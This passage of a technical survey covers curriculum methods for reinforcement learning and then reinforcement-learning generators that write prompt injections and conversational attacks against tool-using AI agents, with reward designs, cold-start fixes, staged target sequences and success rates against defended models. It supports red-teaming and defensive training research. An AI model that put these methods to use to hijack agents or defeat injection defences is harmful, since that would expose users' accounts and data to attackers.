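P_score favours levels with high scores. P_stale favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores came from an earlier version of the agent and may be out of date. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the store held 4,000 levels, half of all episodes were replays, and ρ was 0.3. P_score was based on ranks, and its setting made the second-ranked level about a tenth as likely to be chosen as the first.

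The original version trains the agent on both the new random levels and the replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues showed that the random levels weaken the minimax-regret guarantee. They treat the random source and the store as two teachers, where the store supplies a fraction p of the training and the random source the rest. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the smallest achievable value by up to

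2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and each source supplies half the training, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 in that case.

They also constructed an example in which this loss occurs, with two special scenarios and many ordinary ones. One policy earns 1 in the first special scenario and 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for the second. An agent that chooses between these two at random has a regret of 0.5 in each special scenario, and no policy has a lower worst case. Two more cautious policies each earn a little over 0.5 in one special scenario, 0 in the other, and a little over 0.25 in every ordinary one. If half of the training comes from random scenarios, the cautious policies earn slightly more on average, and an agent that mixes them has a worst-case regret of almost 0.75.

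Robust PLR trains the agent only on replayed levels. When the program draws a new random level, the agent plays it only to produce a score for it. With this change, the bound reduces to the original guarantee at equilibrium. Robust PLR made half as many updates as ordinary replay over the same number of steps and still performed better in both environments tested.

| Method | Mazes, Jiang and colleagues | Racing, Jiang and colleagues |
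|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Ordinary level replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust level replay | 0.6 | 534 |

The maze column averages the eight test mazes. The racing column gives the mean return on 20 tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to reproduce with 12 control points. Each figure comes from ten training runs. Robust replay scored three times as high as PAIRED in the mazes and more than 500 points higher in racing. In racing it also outscored a published agent with a more elaborate network, which reached 477 points after training for several hundred times as many steps. Jiang and colleagues had only one trained copy of that agent, so this comparison is weak.

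They were surprised that random search did so well. One explanation they offer is that only a few features of a level may affect its regret much, even if the level has many settings. Random draws would then produce a high-regret level fairly often, and choosing the best draw would be quicker than training a network to build one.

ACCEL (Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2022) adds editing to replay. It takes levels from the store, changes them at random, for example by adding or removing walls, and scores the edited levels in the same way as new ones (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*). The hard levels therefore come from easier ones that the agent had been learning from, instead of having to appear complete in a single random draw. Difficulty can rise quickly this way, and ACCEL does well at training a simulated two-legged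 walker to cross obstacle courses, which are hard to produce by random drawing.

### Repairing the learned generator

Mediratta and colleagues asked whether PAIRED's poor results came from the idea of a learned generator or from how researchers had trained it. They found two faults. First, the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell to almost nothing early in training, and it then produced only a narrow set of sparse mazes. Second, in the racing game, the target agent fell behind on easy tracks and never caught up.

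For the first fault, they added an entropy bonus to the rewards of the generator and both agents, which encourages each network to keep its choices varied. For the second, they used the reference agent as a teacher. Since the generator is trained to produce levels that the reference agent can solve and the target agent cannot, the reference agent's behaviour in those levels shows the target agent how to solve them. At regular intervals, an extra training term moved the target agent's action probabilities towards those of the reference agent. In a two-way version, the reference agent also copied the target agent.

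| Method | 25-wall mazes | Mazes with 0–60 walls | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| With one-way copying | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| With two-way copying | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Bonus and one-way copying | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Bonus and two-way copying | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Best replay method tested | 0.64 (robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) | 531 (robust PLR) |

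The maze figures are the average share of test mazes solved, over 12 mazes and five training runs, and the racing figures are average returns over ten runs. The entropy bonus alone accounts for most of the improvement. In racing, it raised the average from 26 to 498, and adding two-way copying raised it to 641, 110 points above robust replay. In the mazes, the repaired versions came close to the replay methods but did not beat them.

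The copying results are less consistent. Two-way copying worked best in racing and one-way copying in the 25-wall mazes, while in the third environment copying did not improve on the entropy bonus alone. Mediratta and colleagues think one-way copying was enough in the 25-wall mazes because the two agents performed about equally well there. A developer with a new environment would have to search for the version that works best. Mediratta and colleagues tried up to five strengths for the generator's entropy bonus in racing, four for the agents', five for the copying term and several intervals between copies.

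They tuned these settings on some of the final tests, using three of the 20 test tracks (the German, Italian and Singaporean circuits) for the racing agents and three of the 12 test mazes for the maze agents. Jiang and colleagues had also tuned their maze agents on three of their own test mazes. The averages are therefore probably somewhat high for every method. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 26 and 641, but it could matter to a difference as small as that between 0.59 and 0.64.

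In another experiment, Mediratta and colleagues kept PAIRED's two agents but replaced its generator with ACCEL's random editor. In the mazes, this combination did worse than both PAIRED with the entropy bonus and ACCEL. On the two-legged walker, it beat PAIRED but not ACCEL. ACCEL scores levels with a simpler estimate from a single agent, and the experiment suggests that this estimate is better for finding useful levels than the gap between two learning agents.

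### Estimating regret with one agent

Level replay and ACCEL have no reference agent, so they estimate regret from the target agent's own record. Most agents of this kind also train a value function, V(s), which predicts the return the agent will still earn from situation s. The first estimate looks for places where the agent did better than this prediction:

Positive value loss = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 )

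T is the length of the episode, and δ_k is the prediction error at step k, which is the reward received plus the (discounted) value predicted for the next situation, minus the value predicted for the current one. The numbers γ and λ, both at most 1, reduce the weight of errors further in the future. The formula counts only cases where the agent does better than it expected, on the reasoning that an agent that sometimes does so has found something it could learn to do reliably.

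Jiang and colleagues note that this estimate is biased, because the outcomes it measures all come from the agent's current policy, which may be poor. Their second estimate replaces those outcomes with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever earned on that level:

Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

If an agent once earned 0.9 on a maze and now expects 0.3 throughout the episode, the score is 0.6. The score works well for levels that the agent has solved by chance or has forgotten how to solve. An agent that has never solved a level has an R_max of 0 and usually expects almost nothing, so the score is also close to 0, even if a better agent would find the level easy. A reference agent that had already learned to solve the level could detect the missed opportunity. Rutherford and colleagues later found that these two estimates are poor guides to which levels an agent is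 ready to learn from.

The 2026 paper *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead and colleagues, addresses both the regret estimate and the generator's delayed reward. Its estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, is based on how much worse an action turns out than the agent expected. A large shortfall suggests that the agent was in a position to do well and made a mistake. An impossible maze produces no shortfall because the agent learns to expect no reward there, and a maze the agent always solves produces little.

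To address the late reward, Mead and colleagues have the generator build the environment while the agent moves through it. The generator then receives feedback throughout the episode and can connect a reward to the few choices that came just before it, instead of to the whole maze. They report that this combination did better than earlier methods, and that its advantage grew with the size of the environment, as one would expect if long construction caused the trouble. However, a generator that builds during the episode can react to what the agent does. If researchers paired it with a reference agent, it could collude with that agent in a way that a finished maze prevents. An estimate that uses one agent avoids that risk because there is no second agent for the generator to favour.

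### Web pages and programs as environments

Gur, Jaques and colleagues applied the PAIRED idea to websites in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their generator builds a site by choosing which ready-made parts, such as text boxes, date pickers and buttons, go on each page. The target agent must then complete a task on the site, such as filling in and submitting a form. These tasks are hard to learn because the agent must fill in every required field correctly before it earns the main reward, so one extra field can sharply reduce its chance of success.

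If an untrained agent fills in each field correctly with probability 0.3, it completes a two-field form about 9% of the time but a six-field form less than 0.1% of the time. Neither agent will have solved the longer form, so the regret estimate will be close to zero and give little help. Gur and colleagues therefore used the flexible form of regret, in which the reference agent is whichever agent does better, and added a difficulty reward that encourages the generator to build harder sites when the agents succeed and easier ones when they fail. They report about four times the success rate of the strongest method they compared it with.

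This is much closer than a maze to what web-browsing agents do today, though the scenarios are harmless. The generator can make a form long or confusing but cannot write a message designed to mislead the agent. It is also limited to the parts it is given, so every failure it finds is on a combination of known kinds of task.

*COvolve* (2026) removes the fixed list of parts by using a language model to write each environment as a program. A language model also writes the agent's policy as a program, so neither side is a network trained by reinforcement learning. The two sides take turns in a zero-sum game. The environment writer looks for environments in which the current policies do badly, and the policy writer then looks for a policy that handles them. To prevent the agent from forgetting how to solve older environments, the system keeps its earlier policies and calculates the mixture of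 them that performs best against the whole collection of environments. The experiments covered driving in a town, mazes and navigation among geometric obstacles, and the environments became more complex as the game went on.

Writing environments as code greatly enlarges Θ, the set of allowed scenarios, because a program can change an environment's rules as well as its layout. It also adds ways to produce broken or impossible environments. *COvolve* rewards the environment writer when the policies do poorly, as in minimax, so it needs a separate check that each environment can be solved. A language model starts with useful information about what a street or maze normally looks like, but it doesn't learn from round to round unless the results are added to its prompt or used to update its weights.

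### What favours a learned generator and what favours replay

Replay is easier to run and has fewer ways to fail. The random source cannot settle on a narrow set of levels, and no second agent can collude with it. The priorities in the store change as soon as the program scores a level again, whereas a learned generator changes through many small updates. Jiang and colleagues report that reaching 250 million maze steps took about 40 hours of computing time with random levels, 100 hours with replay and 160 hours with PAIRED.

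Another advantage of the store for safety work is that it keeps the scenarios themselves. A developer can rerun a stored level on a later version of the agent to see whether the failure is still there, whereas a learned generator may have stopped producing that level by then.

A learned generator has the advantage when useful scenarios are rare. If one random draw in a million is useful, replay needs about a million trial episodes to find each one, and it can reuse only levels that the random source has already produced. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect random search to struggle in more complex environments. A trained network can also apply what it learned from one scenario to others it has never built, while replay and ACCEL find levels one at a time.

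The direct evidence still leans towards replay. Even after the repairs to PAIRED, Robust PLR and ACCEL kept a small lead in both kinds of maze. The repaired generator won clearly only in racing, with settings that Mediratta and colleagues had searched for in that environment. All of these tests used mazes and tracks, where random sampling produces a playable level fairly often. Jiang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by replaying levels from PAIRED's generator instead of random ones. This did better than PAIRED alone but worse than robust replay of random levels in both environments.

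When the scenario is a message or a web page, replay cannot rely on random generation, because randomly chosen letters almost never form, for example, an email that a person could have sent. A language model can supply plausible text, and a developer can then either store and replay its best scenarios or train the model to write more like them.

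## Training a language model that writes scenarios

A generator that writes text has the same difficulty as one that builds mazes, because it makes a long series of choices and receives one reward at the end. *Learning to Inject* sets this out as a decision problem for AutoInject, a generator of prompt injections. Before each choice, the generator's situation consists of the attacker's goal g, a description c of the user's task, and the tokens it has written so far:

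s_t = (g, c, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The policy adds each token a_t it chooses to the end of the text. A program then places the finished text where the target agent will read it, such as the body of an email, and a judge checks what the agent does on the user's task. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average reward its texts earn.

A pretrained language model starts with an advantage over the networks that build mazes, because it can already write fluent text. But each text gets only a single reward, so if a 30-token text works because of three of its tokens, the update makes all 30 more probable. This mistaken increase for the other 27 is corrected only when the generator also uses them in texts that fail.

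### From a predicted reward to a group comparison

In 2022 Perez and colleagues trained their generator in stages. It began as a copy of Gopher, the language model behind the chatbot they were testing, and wrote questions from a one-line prompt. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive replies, so it had trained on thousands of successful questions before reinforcement learning began.

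The generator's reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.69 for an estimate of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.9 and 4.61 for 0.99, so the generator earned a little more for a reply rated slightly more likely to be offensive, even when neither reply counted as a failure. It earned −3 for any text without a question mark. A penalty kept the generator close to the model it started from. With the weakest penalty, it elicited offensive replies most often but was also most repetitive. With the strongest, its questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human testers.

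Perez and colleagues also trained a value network to predict the reward, and updated the generator according to how far each attempt beat the prediction. This difference is called the advantage. *PISmith* (2026), a later method for training prompt-injection generators, points out that a value network takes a lot of computing power. Most recent generators use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative, which drops the value network and compares attempts with one another. The generator writes a group of texts for the same goal and context, and each text gets

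advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two texts in a group of eight succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the successful texts more probable and those of the failures less probable. If only one text succeeds, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so each success gets more weight when successes are rarer. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the generator's probabilities and penalises drift from the original model.

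### The cold start

The group comparison gives no signal when all eight texts fail or all eight succeed, because every advantage is then zero. *Climbing the Hill* calls a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. When each text succeeds with probability s, a group of K texts is informative with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

About 90% of groups of eight are informative when the success rate is 25%, and about 8% when it is 1%. At 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 is informative, so the developer needs about 10,000 runs of the target agent for each useful update. The paper uses the term "cold-start problem" for the extreme case, in which the generator never finds a first success. In its experiments, two methods designed for rare successes, PISmith and RL-Hammer, trained generators directly against the OpenAI models GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Both methods ended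 with an attack success rate of 0%, even when the generator had ten attempts at each case.

### Ranking the failures

One remedy is to reward some failures more than others. In AutoInject, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini in most runs) reads the new text and the best text so far, reasons about which is more likely to make the agent carry out the injected task, and gives a verdict. The program takes the probability that this model assigns to the new text being better and adds it to the reward:

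R = 0.7 × r_sec + 0.3 × r_util + γ × r_pref

r_sec records whether the agent carried out the injected action, r_util records whether it still completed the user's task, and r_pref is the comparison. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 by the time training has used half its allotted runs.

Early in training, the comparison score can outweigh actual success. A text that fails, leaves the user's task intact and scores 0.9 in the comparison gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02. A text that succeeds, spoils the user's task and scores 0.3 gets only 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94. In the second half of training, the same texts get 0.39 and 0.73, so the successful one ranks higher. Lowering the comparison's weight limits how long the generator is rewarded for texts that fail but get high scores from the second model.

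The experiments used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, workplace and Slack accounts in which programs check whether the agent took the injected action and whether it completed the user's task. Pairing its 97 user tasks with injected tasks gives 949 cases. AutoInject's generator is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that adds up to 30 tokens after a fixed, hand-written injection. It trains on one case at a time, starting each time from the pretrained model and using at most 260 runs of the target agent. This makes it similar to searches that start afresh on each case. It is also slow, taking about an hour and a half to use the full budget for one case.

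| Target agent | Best hand-written template | Random search with AutoInject's reward | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (144 banking cases) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the agent carried out the injected action. Random search is a fairer comparison for AutoInject than a template, because it has the same reward and the same budget of up to 260 texts per case, while a template is a single fixed text. The search repeatedly changed 30% of the best text so far and kept any improvement. It came within three points of the trained generator against GPT-4.1-nano, but training made a much larger difference against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

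Ablations measure the effects of the comparison and the training separately. On the banking cases against GPT-5-nano, sampling from an untrained generator and keeping the best text succeeded in 17.4% of cases. Adding only the comparison raised this to 19.4%, adding only the training raised it to 25.0%, and adding both raised it to 36.6%. The comparison therefore helped mostly by providing a signal for training. GPT-4.1-nano was much easier to attack. The untrained generator succeeded in 90.5% of the banking cases, and the full method in 97.7%.

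The second term of the reward, for completing the user's task, favours attacks that a user would not notice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75.0% of the banking tasks with no attack present and 98.5% under AutoInject's attacks. *Learning to Inject* attributes such gains to the reward. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because it counts a user's task as preserved if any one attack attempt succeeded and left the task complete, so the agent gets many more chances than it had without an attack.

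AutoInject also broke 7 of 32 hard cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, while the best template broke one. The evaluation did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model kept asking the user for clarification before acting and AgentDojo expects an agent to act at once. The paper suggests that training agents to seek confirmation before sensitive actions may be a useful defence.

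A classifier's confidence can fall before its verdict flips, so it can also be used to give different rewards to attempts that leave the verdict unchanged. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to alter a few words of a harmful request, and rewarded it according to how far each change lowered the confidence of Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, in the correct label. Training took less compute because it did not run the language models that the generator later attacked, but a request that fools the classifier may not fool those models. The trained generator did better than an untrained one in all six settings, and better than an established search method in four. None of the three formulas tested for turning the drop in confidence into a reward was consistently best.

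### Choosing tasks the generator can sometimes win

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a generator called Slingshot to attack through conversation. The target agent, called the Operator, controls tools such as an email account and a bank account. Slingshot sends it messages as an outside party and tries to get it to use a tool in a way it would normally refuse. Slingshot has no tools and plants nothing in the Operator's files. An attack succeeds if a program finds that the Operator made the required tool calls with the right details. Both models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and Slingshot has 7 billion parameters while the Operator has 32 billion.

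Nellessen and Kachman describe this as training from a cold start, meaning that they gave the generator no example attacks. They still made sure it would have successes to learn from. They first ran the untrained generator 100 times on each candidate task and kept 70 training tasks on which it succeeded 6% to 20% of the time and most failures were refusals. They wanted failures to be refusals because an Operator may also fail a task through incompetence, and a generator trained on such tasks would only learn to give clearer instructions. They sampled 16 attempts per group. At those success rates, between 63% and 97% of groups would be informative, so they did not face the problem that stopped PISmith against GPT-5.6.

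Half of the training attempts met an Operator with an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives from its developer. The other half met one whose prompt added that every message might be malicious. Training only against the lenient version risks teaching attacks that fail elsewhere, and the strict version alone gives too few successes. The reward was

R = (success + shaping) × quit × refusal × gibberish

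Success is 1 or 0. Shaping is a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for how coherent the attack's strategy is, whatever the outcome. The other three factors are normally 1, but they cut the reward to 0.4 of its value if the Operator ends the conversation, to half if it refuses, and to between 0.1 and 0.2 if the text is repetitive nonsense. An attack that scores 0.8 for strategy earns 1.8 if it works and 0.4 if the Operator refuses.

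Nellessen and Kachman ran the finished generator 100 times on each of 41 held-out tasks, on which the untrained model had succeeded at most 6% of the time. The generator succeeded on an average of 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model with a prompt advising it how to attack. On tasks with at least one success, the average number of attempts needed fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The chance of succeeding within ten attempts averaged 80.4%, so the generator either succeeded at a task almost at once or was unlikely to succeed at all. Training took 156 GPU-hours.

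The held-out tasks were probably similar to the training tasks. Nellessen and Kachman expanded a set of handwritten seed tasks into 575 variants by swapping names and documents and changing the phrasing, so a test task may differ from a training task only in those details. The generator still reached 58.5% without the shaping score, when every failure earned zero and it could learn only from successes. This suggests that the choice of tasks did more than the shaping to get training started.

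The generator settled on short commands of about 70 tokens that read more like system instructions than conversation, although the researchers had expected it to learn elaborate social manipulation. They then ran it against other models without further training.

| Target | Untrained generator, plain prompt | Untrained generator, attack prompt | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (trained against) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
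| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The first column gives the baselines for judging the effect of training. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out 40.7% of the requests when the untrained generator simply pursued the goal, so training added about 15 points. Against GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, the trained generator did slightly worse than the untrained one.

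Nellessen and Kachman note that Meta-SecAlign 8B was more vulnerable than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that training against prompt injection may have weakened its resistance to other attacks. Even the plain prompt succeeded 20.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 0.4% against Llama, which supports the idea that the weakness was general. However, they ran Meta-SecAlign without the separate channel for untrusted content that its defence relies on.

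### Starting on a weaker target

Choosing tasks with a 6% success rate is impossible if the untrained generator fails at every task. RL-Hammer (2025) therefore trains the generator on an undefended model and a defended one at the same time, so that the undefended model supplies successes. *PISmith* objects that this raises the cost of training and leaves the underlying problem of rare rewards in place. Joint training did not help against GPT-5.6, because successes against the undefended model never led to one against GPT-5.6.

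*Climbing the Hill* trains a generator against a series of target models, each harder than the last, and keeps the generator's weights between stages. The tasks, the training method (PISmith) and the generator's instructions stay the same. The generator must already succeed occasionally against the next target. To check this, the developer freezes the generator, runs it on the training tasks against each candidate, and picks the most robust model it succeeds against at least once. This takes far less compute than finding out after a full stage of training that the target was too hard.

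The 4-billion-parameter generator was trained on the GitHub tasks of AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. It was tested on all three areas. In each pair of figures below, the first is the attack success rate per attempt, and the second is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Training sequence | Tested on GPT-5.6-Luna | Tested on GPT-5.6-Terra |
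|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not tested | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

The choice of first and intermediate targets mattered. Success within ten attempts stayed below 2% when training started on GPT-4o-mini or left out Luna. AutoInject's results help explain why GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target. AutoInject broke 50.4% of AgentDojo cases against that model and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, and a very weak target rewards attacks that fail against a stronger one. GPT-5-nano is presumably also more closely related to the GPT-5.6 models, and this experiment does not separate the effect of that relationship from the effect of its greater resistance to attack. The attacks on Terra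 generalised imperfectly to new kinds of task, with success within ten attempts at 58.3% on the GitHub tasks, 45.0% on daily life and 31.7% on shopping.

The trained generator also worked against models outside the sequence. Without further training, it succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna and 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training on Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its success rate against that model to 82.3%. A developer whose generator can break one robust model may not need to repeat the whole sequence to break the next.

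If successful examples already exist, supervised training on them can replace a weaker target, as it did for Perez and colleagues. *SABER* (2026) tested this step on a generator that attacks robot-control models by using tools to edit the robot's instructions. Without the supervised stage, the attack success rate was 5.8% lower. The generator also made fewer edits and used its tools less, apparently because it learned to limit both before it learned to succeed.

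### Seeing the agent's response

A generator could also learn more from each attempt if it saw how the agent responded and could try again. Nellessen and Kachman tested this directly with Slingshot by training one version that could send up to three messages and read the replies in between, and another that sent only one. On the held-out tasks, the first version's success rate peaked at 77.4% and the second's at 73.1%. This small difference is weak evidence about harder targets, because one short command was often enough for these tasks. OpenAI gives its generators a much fuller view, including the target agent's reasoning, which Slingshot's generator doesn't see.

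### A generator that takes its goal in words

Each of these generators learned to pursue a narrow kind of goal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted a generator that could pursue any attack goal a tester described in a sentence, including goals absent from its training. Their targets were chat models without tools.

For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric describing a successful attack. Combining the examples and disguises produced 36,220 training prompts. The generator, Qwen3-8B, writes an attack for each prompt, and a judge model applies the rubric to the target's reply. A successful attack earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and output that the program cannot read as an attack earns −0.2. The penalty teaches the generator to follow the format, but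 the reward does not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The method could work without partial credit for near misses because the generator already succeeded 33.9% of the time before training.

The best version had a success rate of 85% on the goals used in training. On held-out goals it reached 29.4%, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model, and another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%. The drop from 85% is partly due to a change in scoring. A language model with a rubric scored the training goals, while fixed detector programs scored the held-out goals, and some of those programs checked for something other than what the rewritten goal described. Every version scored zero on a few goals for this reason. The gain of 8 to 17 points on held-out goals is modest but real. Success on some of these goals peaked early in training, which suggests that the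 generator was overfitting to the training goals.

Fixed detectors worked poorly as a training reward. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained a generator on a single goal with a detector supplying the reward, it wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited flaws in the detector. They found little of this when they used many goals and rubrics. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved the results but also made some training runs break down.

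### What the generator must be able to observe

Most of these papers call their methods black-box, meaning the generator has no access to the target's weights. Training still requires that someone can measure the outcome.

| Work | What the generator reads while writing | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | A one-line prompt | A classifier that reads the target's reply |
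| *Learning to Inject* | The injected goal and the user's task | Checks on the injected action and the user's task, and a comparison model |
| Nellessen and Kachman | The goal, the type of environment, the Operator's replies and shortened tool results | Records of the Operator's tool calls, and a judge model |
| *Climbing the Hill* | The user's task, the content around the injection and the injected goal | A check on the injected action, for every target in the sequence |
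| Padmakumar and colleagues | The goal, an example and a disguise | A judge model that reads the target's reply |

An outside attacker can sometimes see whether an injected action happened, for example because a stolen file arrives in an inbox the attacker controls. Normally, only the user and the developer can see whether the user's own task was completed. *Learning to Inject* acknowledges this and treats checking for task completion as optional. Slingshot's generator reads only the Operator's messages, but its reward comes from the environment's own records, which an outsider would have only in a copy of the system.

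An outsider can train against such a copy, but the attacks may not carry over to the real target. In AutoInject, texts trained against GPT-5-nano for one injected goal and reused across 16 banking tasks succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 7.9% against GPT-4.1-nano, and less than 3% against two Gemini models.

A developer can train against the real target, reset it after every attempt and run it as often as the budget allows, without any risk that the provider will notice and block the account. It can also read the agent's reasoning and every tool call, including those hidden from outside observers. The developer's earlier models could help with the cold start, when a generator needs easier targets, because they probably share weaknesses with the current model and fail more often.

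## Detecting and preventing collapse onto a few exploits

A generator can reach a high attack success rate by rewording one trick for every task. Researchers call this convergence on a few strategies collapse, or mode collapse. Collapse matters little for checking whether an agent has a weakness, but it is a serious problem for a developer who plans to train the agent on the results, because thousands of versions of one trick may teach the agent to resist only that trick.

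### Why generators repeat themselves

Suppose three strategies work against an email agent: claiming that the user's task is already finished, presenting the injected request as an item on a to-do list, and posing as the agent's developer. They succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of attempts. The developer wants to know about all three, but a generator that divides its attempts evenly earns an average reward of 0.8, and one that uses only the first strategy earns 0.9. Average reward is always highest when the generator uses only the best strategy. If all three worked equally well, every mixture would earn the same reward, so the reward would not push the generator to return to a strategy it had dropped.

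The group comparison in GRPO makes this worse once a trick has become reliable. Suppose seven of the eight texts in a group use the familiar trick and one uses a new strategy. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the new strategy gets no credit. If only the new text fails, its advantage is (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ −2.65, and the update makes its tokens much less probable. New strategies also become rare, and one that the generator uses once in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

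Collapse can also happen when almost none of the generator's attempts succeed, as *PISmith* describes for training against strong defences. The rare successes get large advantages, so the update strongly favours their exact wording. As the generator's texts become more alike, it is less likely to find a different success, which narrows its output further. Eventually the texts in a group are nearly identical and all get the same reward, so the update vanishes before the generator has found a strategy that works widely.

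### The "invisible" questions

Perez and colleagues' question writer, which put the word "invisible" into most of its questions, is an early example. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was one of two terms in its training loss:

loss = α × (divergence from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

Perez and colleagues added the divergence term to stop the generator from settling on a single high-reward question, and they tried α at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The generator trained at 0.3 produced the "invisible" questions, which typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. By attack success rate alone, that generator was about eleven times better than the untrained one.

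*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the method on a smaller scale, with GPT-2 Large as the generator. It measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the questions share more of their word sequences. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 42.05% to 68.91% and Self-BLEU from 50.96 to 59.48. A second generator, which started out weaker, barely improved (3.71% to 4.15%), and its Self-BLEU fell from 45.02 to 38.81. These two runs are weak evidence that repetition grows when the generator finds something that works.

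### More attacks without a safer agent

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a generator that finds more attacks also gives the developer better training data. It ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on the 560 AgentDyn cases and kept every attack that worked. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Both methods trained for 250 steps, but PISmith made 64 attempts per step and RL-Hammer made 128, so about 45% of PISmith's attempts succeeded, compared with about 13% of RL-Hammer's. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods broke similar shares of the cases, 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

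He and colleagues then trained a copy of each agent on each collection, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the speakers in a chat. The other two were searches that could rewrite an attack about 250 times per case. The table gives each agent's worst result over the three attacks, as the number of cases out of 40 in which it carried out the injected task. The final column is for a generator that He and colleagues designed to avoid collapse.

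| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

The agents trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four settings. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the widest gap, 19 hijacked cases against 11, comes from a small test. A rough 95% interval for that 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, so it just includes zero. In the other settings, the two collections differ by one or two cases. If each setting were independent and equally likely to favor either collection,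 PISmith's would do worse in at least three of the four about 31% of the time.

So this is weak evidence that the larger collection made agents less safe, and somewhat better evidence that thousands of extra attacks brought no large benefit. The advantage of PIPETTE's attacks is clearer, because they gave the lowest count in every row. Across all four settings, agents trained on them failed 15 times, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. These totals come from 160 tests that reuse the same 40 cases, so they are weaker evidence than results from 160 separate cases would be.

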